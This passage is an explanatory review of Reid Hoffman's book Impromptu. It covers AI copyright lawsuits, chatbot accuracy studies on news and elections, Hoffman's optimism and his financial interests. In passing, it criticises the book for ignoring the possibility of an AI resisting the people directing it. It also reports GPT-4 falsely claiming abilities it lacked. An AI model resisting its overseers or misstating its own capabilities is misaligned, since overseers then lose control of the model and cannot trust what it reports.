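Many artists and authors have gone to court instead. The American cases mostly depend on fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a model on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) dates the settlement's approval to July 2026. Also in June 2025, another judge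 decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in Meta's favour, largely because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales. Both judges ruled on the facts before them, so neither decision gives AI companies general permission to train on copyrighted work (EconoTimes, *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*, 2026).

The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training, however, ruled against the developer. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit upheld a judgment against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search tool on material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law that Thomson Reuters editors write. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, welcomed the decision for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance's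 *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls it a disservice to fair use.

The ruling may matter less for chatbots than either side suggests. Ross's tool competed directly with Westlaw and answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions, according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). It did not write new text. The judges called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", as Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* reports. Their decision also does not bind the federal court in New York, where the New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft.

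The New York case is closer to the situation Hoffman describes. The publishers argue that neither training on their articles nor looking them up to answer a question is fair use, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). The US government has sided with the AI companies on training, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

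One dispute is over "market dilution", the theory that AI companies harm authors by filling the market with competing work, even if no single output copies a particular book. GPT-4 had written nearly the same thing to Hoffman, that a flood of generic work could "dilute the value and demand" for originals. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, tells the court that such harms are speculative, and that copyright is a poor fit for them because they are collective and copyright gives rights to individuals. He may be right about the law, in which case artists who lose income this way will need the economic policies that Hoffman left for others to work out. In early November 2026 the publishers were still waiting for a ruling, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, and Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand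 on AI Training*, described the whole question as unsettled.

### Flooding the zone with truth

In the Journalism chapter, Hoffman proposes that news organisations work faster, engage readers better and "flood the zone with truth". With the last phrase he is responding to Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, who said in 2018 that the way to deal with the media was to "flood the zone with shit".

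Impromptu predicted that reporters would work faster by using AI to search public records and social media for stories, transcribe interviews and draft headlines. News sites would engage readers by letting them ask questions. A reader could ask the Wall Street Journal for hundred-word summaries of its most popular technology stories, or ask the New York Times to rebut one of its columnists using its archive. Hoffman had noticed that each answer from GPT-4 made him want to ask more questions, and he thought news sites could benefit if their readers responded the same way.

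His third proposal is a "Fact Check" button on every article. It would send the article to an independent site, where AI would check the statistics, describe the people quoted and test whether the images were genuine. He admits that many people want fake news because it supports what they already believe. He hopes the button would at least separate publishers who invite checking from those who don't.

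To show what journalists would be up against, Hoffman prints a news story in which Vladimir Putin calls AI disinformation tools "weapons of mass destruction", then immediately reveals that GPT-4 wrote it in seconds. The demonstration works because the story is well made. It includes experts who question Putin's sincerity and a quote from an invented Estonian official. It also carries the byline of a real New York Times reporter, Anton Troianovski, so anyone who copied the story without Hoffman's explanation would be spreading a false article under Troianovski's name.

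Some newspapers have built the kind of tool Hoffman described. The Financial Times began testing Ask FT in 2024, and the Washington Post launched Ask The Post AI later that year. Both answer readers' questions using the paper's own articles. The fact-check button has not become common on news sites. One difficulty is that the AI doing the checking can also be wrong, so readers would need a way to verify its results.

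Hoffman thought that journalists could manage GPT-4's errors because they already had a culture of verification and correction. But two months before the book came out, the technology site CNET reviewed 77 articles it had produced with an AI tool and issued corrections to 41, although its editors had looked at the articles before publication. Editors who are used to colleagues' mistakes may not be ready for fluent text in which any figure could be wrong.

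### Good enough knowledge

Hoffman's chapter on hallucinations describes four kinds: nonsense, which is easy to spot; plausible errors, which he considers the worst; claims to abilities the model lacks; and falsehoods that a user requests in order to deceive. The fourth kind is misuse rather than hallucination, since a model that writes a fake story for a user has done what it was asked to do. The Creativity chapter contains an example of the third kind, GPT-4's claim that "GPT" could create 3D models for architects. When Hoffman said he thought it only produced text, GPT-4 replied that other versions could do such things.

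The chapter begins with complaints about Wikipedia from the mid-2000s that sound as if they are about ChatGPT. One critic advises readers to "double-check everything", and another calls it a "flawed and irresponsible research tool". Hoffman argues that Wikipedia succeeded because it was free and easy to reach. Many people used it and found its mistakes, and it improved. He quotes its co-founder Jimmy Wales, who called it "good enough knowledge, depending on what your purpose is". Hoffman thinks LLMs had already reached that standard by early 2023, since they answer more kinds of questions than Wikipedia, and faster. He also uses the comparison to argue against regulating LLMs too early.

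Hoffman is right that a source can be useful despite its errors, and right to ask how many errors people already accept elsewhere. Later research by the British government's AI Security Institute gives him some support. It found that people who used chatbots to look up political issues learned about as much as people who used search engines.

But Wikipedia needed more than popularity to improve, as Hoffman himself explains in the Journalism chapter. Readers can follow an article's sources, see who changed what, and read the arguments over disputed passages. Someone who corrects a mistake usually corrects it for every later reader. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user in private. If a user points out a mistake, the next person who asks may still get the same one. Only the company can fix it for everyone, and it has to find out about it first.

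Hoffman's example of a quick repair is Microsoft's response when its Bing chatbot began behaving strangely in long conversations. Within days, the company limited each conversation to six questions. The limit reduced the strange behaviour but could not make individual answers more accurate.

In a footnote, he also writes that OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 17 percent for InstructGPT, a close relative of ChatGPT, compared with 41 percent for the older GPT-3. Those figures come from OpenAI's announcement of January 2022; the full paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gives 21 percent for InstructGPT. All these rates measure how often a model added something that was not in the text a user supplied, in tasks such as summarising. They are useful to someone who wants a report summarised, but they are weak evidence of how often a model is wrong when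 a user just asks it a question, which is how people use Wikipedia.

### Did the errors go away?

Hoffman predicted that hallucination rates would probably be much lower "in a year or two", which meant by about March 2025. He was right about one kind of task, summarising a text. Since November 2023 the AI company Vectara has run a public leaderboard of how often models add unsupported claims to their summaries, and the best models of 2025 did so less often than GPT-4. But these scores, like OpenAI's figures, are a poor guide to how often a chatbot is wrong when a user simply asks it a question. Studies of how chatbots answer questions about the news are a better guide.

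The largest study is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, carried out with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of them. Poor sourcing was the most common, affecting 31 percent of answers, while 20 percent had significant problems with accuracy.

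The 45 percent includes missing context and links that did not support the answer, so it is not a hallucination rate. Journalists found significant problems in 76 percent of Gemini's answers, against 30 to 37 percent for the other chatbots, and without Gemini the overall figure would be about 34 percent. The broadcasters have an interest in the result because they compete with chatbots for audiences. They also did not rate human-written news by the same standard, so Hoffman's question about how many errors people already accept remains open.

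A similar BBC study, published in February 2025, just before Hoffman's two years ran out, found significant problems in 51 percent of answers. In the BBC's part of the later study, the figure was 37 percent. Hoffman was right about the direction, but too optimistic about the speed if "much lower" means low enough to rely on. The chatbots also refused fewer questions, 0.5 percent in the later study compared with 3 percent in the first.

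The results also show where "good enough" is a fair description. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant problems in 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 47 percent of those about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. Chatbots did better on settled facts, the kind Hoffman meant when he praised easy access to "settled truths", but news is mostly about things that are still changing.

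Links do not solve the problem either. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from one of the broadcaster's satirical programmes as reporting. It linked to a video by the Telegraph, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information in the answer. A reader who saw the link but did not click it would have trusted the answer more than it deserved.

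Chatbots were still making consequential mistakes in the autumn of 2026. Hoffman had asked GPT-4 to imagine voters in 2032 facing false confessions by candidates and a hologram of Jesus in a MAGA cap. Before the 2026 midterms, the more ordinary danger was that a chatbot would give voters the wrong deadline. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on a test of seven AI services for Gardner's nonprofit. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent could have led someone to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

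On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three and ChatGPT in one in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, told NPR that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the ordinary website. NPR's report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), also describes chatbots recommending candidates. AISI measured an average gain in political knowledge, but a voter who gets the wrong date from a chatbot could still miss the election.

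### Where the readers went

Hoffman expected conversations with AI to bring readers to news sites, but many readers now have those conversations with Google or ChatGPT instead. The Financial Times has reported a fall of 25 to 30 percent in visits from search engines, according to the EBU. A Pew Research Center study of Americans' browsing, published in July 2025, found that Google users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits when the page had an AI summary and 15 percent when it did not. Part of that gap may arise because Google shows summaries more often for questions that a short answer can settle.

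News organisations can also lose trust over errors in AI summaries they didn't write. In a BBC survey that the EBU cites, 42 percent of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained mistakes.

Hoffman pointed out that Wikipedia could not have become what it is without more than a century of professional journalism to draw on. Chatbots depend on reporters too. In Gardner's study, local and national news outlets supplied almost 28 percent of citations, and most of those came from local outlets. Hoffman noted that more than 2,200 local American papers had closed since 2005. If a chatbot cites a surviving paper in answer to a voter's question but the voter doesn't click the link, the paper gets no visit that could earn advertising revenue or lead to a subscription.

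## How strong is the argument that AI amplifies people, and how far is the book promotion?

One general argument underlies Hoffman's forecasts for schools, offices and newsrooms. He makes it in the introduction, the *Homo Techne* chapter and the conclusion. He argues that making tools made people human, and that new tools have always hurt somebody but over time have brought much larger gains than losses. He sees GPT-4 as another tool, which works best when a person directs it. In his view, people can choose whether it amplifies or replaces them, so they should take it up with hope and stay in charge.

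### Will better tools make people more human?

Hoffman starts with Lucy, the 3.2-million-year-old skeleton that Donald Johanson found in 1974. He writes that Johanson's decision to count her as "humankind" put tool use above brainpower in our idea of ourselves, and that using tools made the brain grow. Lucy is odd evidence for this, because she is famous for showing that our ancestors walked upright before they had large brains, and nobody found tools with her. Hoffman also refers to seven million years of tool users, but the oldest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old. The broader idea that toolmaking and the brain developed together is still reasonable.

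Hoffman concludes from this history that the people of 2060 will "arguably be more human than us". That claim seems hard to test, because if using tools is what makes people human, people with better tools are more human by definition, whatever their lives are like.

The book's conclusion contains a counterexample to Hoffman's idea that better tools make people more human. He imagines a future in which AI has ended poverty and people let it choose their diets, their homes and when to have children. At his request, GPT-4 writes a passage in the style of Henry David Thoreau, which complains that the machines "have made us forget what it means to be human". Hoffman agrees that such a world wouldn't be a win. Yet its people have the most powerful tools in history, so by his definition they should be more human than anyone before them.

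He could reply that *Homo techne* directs its tools, and that people who leave every decision to a machine no longer do. That is a better definition, and it fits the rest of the book. But it turns the claim about 2060 into a forecast that people will stay in charge, and stone axes are weak evidence for that. The Turkish maths trial is more relevant, but its results are mixed. Students who had practised with GPT Base did worse when working on their own, while those who had practised with GPT Tutor did not.

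### The record of past technologies

Hoffman's historical argument begins with a prediction the magazine publisher Hugo Gernsback made in 1923, that Americans would fly to work in a "helicar" by 1973. Hoffman admires him for dreaming of this so soon after the First World War and the Spanish flu. He then lists what people have achieved since. The average human lifespan has doubled, child mortality has halved in about thirty years, and American emissions of six common air pollutants have fallen by 78 percent since 1970.

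Hoffman acknowledges the harms of technology. When GPT-4 wrote that the fears of the 1920s "did not come to pass", he replied that such fears had come true at other times. He could also have disputed the claim about the 1920s, since bombers were destroying whole cities within twenty years of Gernsback's article.

Some of the best results on his list also depended on law. Hoffman credits regulation and public campaigns with part of the gain in life expectancy, and he dates the fall in pollution from the Clean Air Act, which forced companies to change their technology. The record supports combining new technology with rules, and he would probably agree.

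The good record of past technologies is weaker evidence about the next one than it looks. Suppose twenty inventions as important as fire or the wheel all did more good than harm. Even if each had carried an independent 14 percent chance of disaster, twenty successes in a row would happen about one time in twenty, since 0.86²⁰ is roughly 0.05. For inventions that could kill everyone, the record is even weaker evidence, because nobody would have survived a failure to record it. A good record therefore can't rule out an AI disaster, though this doesn't make one likely.

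Hoffman also claims that "the futures we imagine are inevitably the futures we steer toward". The helicar is weak evidence for this, since Hoffman himself describes companies as "finally on the verge" of building it fifty years after Gernsback's deadline. People also imagine disasters in order to avoid them.

### When the tool works alone

Hoffman compares someone using GPT-4 to a film director coaxing a performance from an actor. If people let the model do all the work without oversight, he writes, it is "a less powerful tool". That was true in early 2023, as GPT-4's mistakes about his friends and their companies showed. But he also tells readers that OpenAI and others hope to build machines that "can operate completely autonomously", though GPT-4 was not one of them, "at least not yet".

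Models have since moved a long way in that direction. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models could complete some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the limit was about an hour. These are largely software tasks, and the models succeed only half the time at that length, so somebody still has to check the work. But giving a model a three-day job and checking the result is very different from the constant back-and-forth in *Impromptu*.

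Hoffman anticipates the problem, writing that as LLMs reduce the effort required of people, "we will need to demand more from ourselves". His best defence is that someone must still decide which tasks are worth doing and whether the results are good. That is a strong reason to keep people in charge, but it doesn't show that employers will need many of them, because one person can supervise a lot of AI work.

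### Whose choice is it?

Amplification may be a personal choice for a novelist or a self-employed designer, but employees often don't get to make it. Hoffman expects AI to make salespeople more productive and then to reduce their number, so a salesperson can embrace the tool and still lose the job. Employers aren't entirely free to choose either, since he predicts that companies that adopt AI sales tools aggressively will beat those that don't.

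Hoffman divides his own AI investments into products that amplify human work and products that "complement" it by automating particular tasks. The second group includes Nuro, which makes driverless delivery vehicles, and Aurora, which develops self-driving technology for cars and trucks. Self-driving trucks may be cheaper and safer, but they don't amplify the work of truck drivers.

Hoffman could answer that he also means a choice by society. He wants retraining and safety nets, and he praises OpenAI for letting millions of people influence AI through their "usage, feedback, and critiques", which he considers more democratic than development in secret. Feedback does improve products, but it gives users no vote on what the company builds next. Hoffman also writes that "Big Tech actually needs to get bigger" to deal with problems like climate change, which is hard to reconcile with his hope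 that AI will be a "decentralized, personally empowering force".

Hoffman deserves credit for rejecting the common excuse that technologies are neutral. He says they "are never neutral" because people build values into them. A car can be used as a weapon or a place to sleep, but its makers designed it for easy and powerful movement, and it has changed the world in ways a bicycle hasn't. The Turkish trial supports his point, since GPT Base and GPT Tutor differed only in how the researchers set them up. The designers' choice mattered more there than the students' attitude to AI.

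Hoffman's practical advice is still sound despite these objections. People who can choose how they use AI have good reason to direct it and check its work, and they don't need a theory of human nature to see why. Whether his optimism about everyone else is justified depends on what employers, developers and governments do.

### Rules, recalls and bans

Hoffman accepts that AI will need regulation and disagrees with others mainly about when. He notes that more than 400 Americans over the age of fifteen hurt themselves in baths and showers every day, and that building codes exist for this reason. He argues that rules for cars and drugs came out of years of use and measurable harm, and that in early 2023 nobody yet knew enough to say which rules LLMs needed. He says he doesn't want to wait for "enough" tragedies, but doesn't say what evidence would be sufficient.

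The comparison with drugs partly weakens his argument. Congress did act on experience, after the medicine Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937, but the law it passed made companies show that a drug was safe before selling it. Hoffman isn't opposed to checks before release, since he quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supporting independent audits before companies release new AI systems. He also complains that developers have published little of their data on errors. Lawmakers could have required them to publish it without waiting for more experience, but he doesn't suggest this.

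Hoffman next argues that software companies can fix or withdraw a faulty product quickly and completely, as Microsoft did when it limited conversations with Bing. This is true of a chatbot that runs on a company's own computers, but not of Stable Diffusion, an image generator he mentions with approval, because its developers released the model itself in 2022 and people run copies at home. A company also cannot undo harm that has already happened, such as a vote that someone missed because a chatbot gave the wrong deadline.

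Hoffman also argues that banning algorithms in advance locks in present injustices, and that nobody should hold AI to a standard of perfection that no existing system meets. He has a point, since a court considering new software should compare it with its current judges. But new systems can also add injustices. His Justice chapter covers bias in predictive policing and describes facial recognition software that more often wrongly matches people with darker skin. A ban on such software can prevent a new harm, and legislators can lift it when the software improves.

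Hoffman says almost nothing about losing control of AI. He mentions newspaper warnings about "rogue AIs" and the robot revolt in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, but he never considers how an AI might resist the people directing it. In the passage with Thoreau, he instead describes the danger that people will willingly hand over their decisions. That is a serious worry, but his remedy of keeping people in charge assumes that the AI will follow instructions.

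Hoffman still emphasized AI's benefits in public later that year. The Computer History Museum's *Humanity + AI* (2023) describes a talk in which he acknowledged that many people see AI as a threat, then spoke of a medical assistant on every smartphone and a tutor for people of every age. Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023) contrasted his belief that AI can help people with the worry among OpenAI directors, including chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, that it could threaten humanity.

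### What Hoffman told readers about his interests

Hoffman had a financial interest in persuading people to use AI, and he is open about much of it. He says in the introduction that he was one of OpenAI's original funders, and in a footnote that he sits on Microsoft's board. He also discloses his investment in JusticeText, whose software helps public defenders analyse video evidence. In the chapter on his own work, he lists companies he backed as a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, including Adept, the document company Coda, the call-centre company Cresta, and Tome, which made presentations from a written description.

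The book does not mention that Hoffman had been a director of OpenAI, or that he co-founded Inflection AI, which made a rival chatbot called Pi. On March 3, 2023, twelve days before he announced the book, he announced that he was leaving OpenAI's board, so he was a director for nearly all the time he was writing it.

Both roles were public. According to Fortune (2023), Hoffman's LinkedIn post announcing his departure from OpenAI's board mentioned Inflection, which had started at Greylock. He said he wanted to invest in companies that used OpenAI's technology, and NECN quotes his concern that the board seat might look like a source of "differential economic advancement". Malay Mail (2023) names Tome as one of the Greylock companies that were paying OpenAI for its tools. In November, Semafor reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Altman had insisted that Hoffman leave and that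 Hoffman was privately unhappy about it. Hoffman declined to comment.

Semafor argued that Hoffman should have stayed, since he didn't run Inflection day to day and its failure would hardly have affected his wealth. But the corporate governance expert Nell Minow told Fortune that directors with conflicts over AI could not solve them by abstaining from particular votes, because AI affects "every aspect of operations and strategy".

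*Impromptu* only partly discloses what Hoffman stood to gain. Someone who read the whole book would know that he had money in AI, but not that he had helped govern the company whose product he was praising. The Microsoft footnote is on page 9, and he doesn't repeat it about 150 pages later when he presents Microsoft's repair of Bing as a reason for patience with regulation.

Some of the book reads like promotion. Tome, one of the investments Hoffman lists, also appears in the discussions of sales, consulting and entrepreneurship. The book predicts dozens of AI companies worth more than $10 billion by the end of the decade. Hoffman explains that he is positioning himself to benefit, then writes, "I hope you will do the same for you and yours." The acknowledgments begin with the leaders of OpenAI and Microsoft.

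*Impromptu* is best read as advocacy by an investor who believes what he says. It includes GPT-4's false claims, its terrible dialogue and a forecast that salespeople will lose their jobs, all of which a brochure would have left out. Hoffman also discusses the science fiction writer Ted Chiang's criticism of ChatGPT at some length, and he hopes critics will keep looking for faults in these systems. His financial interests don't make his arguments wrong, and readers can test those for themselves, but the interests matter more where readers have to trust him, as with his choice of examples and of GPT-4's answers.

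The companies had mixed results. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024 and paid the company about $650 million, largely to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept that June. Grammarly agreed to buy Coda in December 2024, and Tome shut down its presentation product in 2025. Cresta raised another $50 million in late 2024.

### How people received the book

*Impromptu* reached the Wall Street Journal's bestseller list, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Reid Hoffman on the Possibilities of AI* (2023), but few established newspapers or magazines seem to have reviewed it. One of the first signed reviews was Nishant Tiwari's *GPT-4 Co-Writes First Book* (2023), for the data science site Analytics Vidhya. Tiwari was intrigued by the experiment and summarised the book section by section. In a review for Gwangju News in South Korea, Michael Attard calls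 Hoffman "an unabashed believer" in AI's potential to create a better world and "more enlightened humans".

Much of the book's attention came through interviews, where Hoffman could make the case himself. The economist Tyler Cowen recorded his at Greylock's offices. Anne Dwane interviewed Hoffman at the Computer History Museum. She is from Village Global, the venture capital firm that Hoffman's co-author Ben Casnocha helped to found, and more than 70 percent of the audience were already excited about AI. The book's bestseller place and the friendly interviews are evidence of interest in the subject and in Hoffman, but the interviewers didn't criticize his argument much.

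### What he has kept and what he has changed

Hoffman returned to the argument in *Superagency: What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future* (2025), written with Greg Beato, whom he thanks in *Impromptu*. The subtitle repeats a question from the earlier book. Hoffman still wanted developers to release AI gradually and learn from its users, and the book's page on his website again stresses "keeping individual users at the heart of development". But he now included in the debate the people he calls "doomers", who fear that AI could destroy humanity. He counts himself among the "bloomers", who are optimistic but accept that AI carries risks.

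In *Impromptu* Hoffman had asked readers to face uncertainty "with hope and confidence", but by 2026 he was putting more emphasis on both danger and inequality. In *AI for All Americans*, Hoffman (2026) writes that there is "genuine existential risk" and that experts are debating in good faith how to deal with it, through independent safety evaluations, government oversight and international cooperation. He also writes that Americans are right to demand that AI serve their needs and not just "the already rich and powerful". He argues that the people building AI can't ask the public to welcome it on faith while warning that it threatens jobs and perhaps lives.

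Sputnik's *美媒：领英联合创始人呼吁向怀疑者展示人工智能的好处* (2026), a Russian state agency's summary of a Washington Post interview with Hoffman, reports that he suggested sharing AI's benefits through free assistants that would help Americans with medical, educational and legal problems. That would give people access to AI whatever their employers decided. According to the same second-hand account, he acknowledged that people could use AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but urged caution about slowing its development because AI could also strengthen cyber defences and speed up work on vaccines.

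His financial interests had widened too. *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX is 'not an AI company'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes him as an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic. *Reid Hoffman predicts a 'cyber hurricane' next year* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in December he predicted a "cyber hurricane" in 2027 and said people might have to rewrite the internet to withstand AI. That is a much larger repair than the quick software recalls he described in 2023. He remained an optimist, and told Fortune that every new technology seems "kind of alien" at first.
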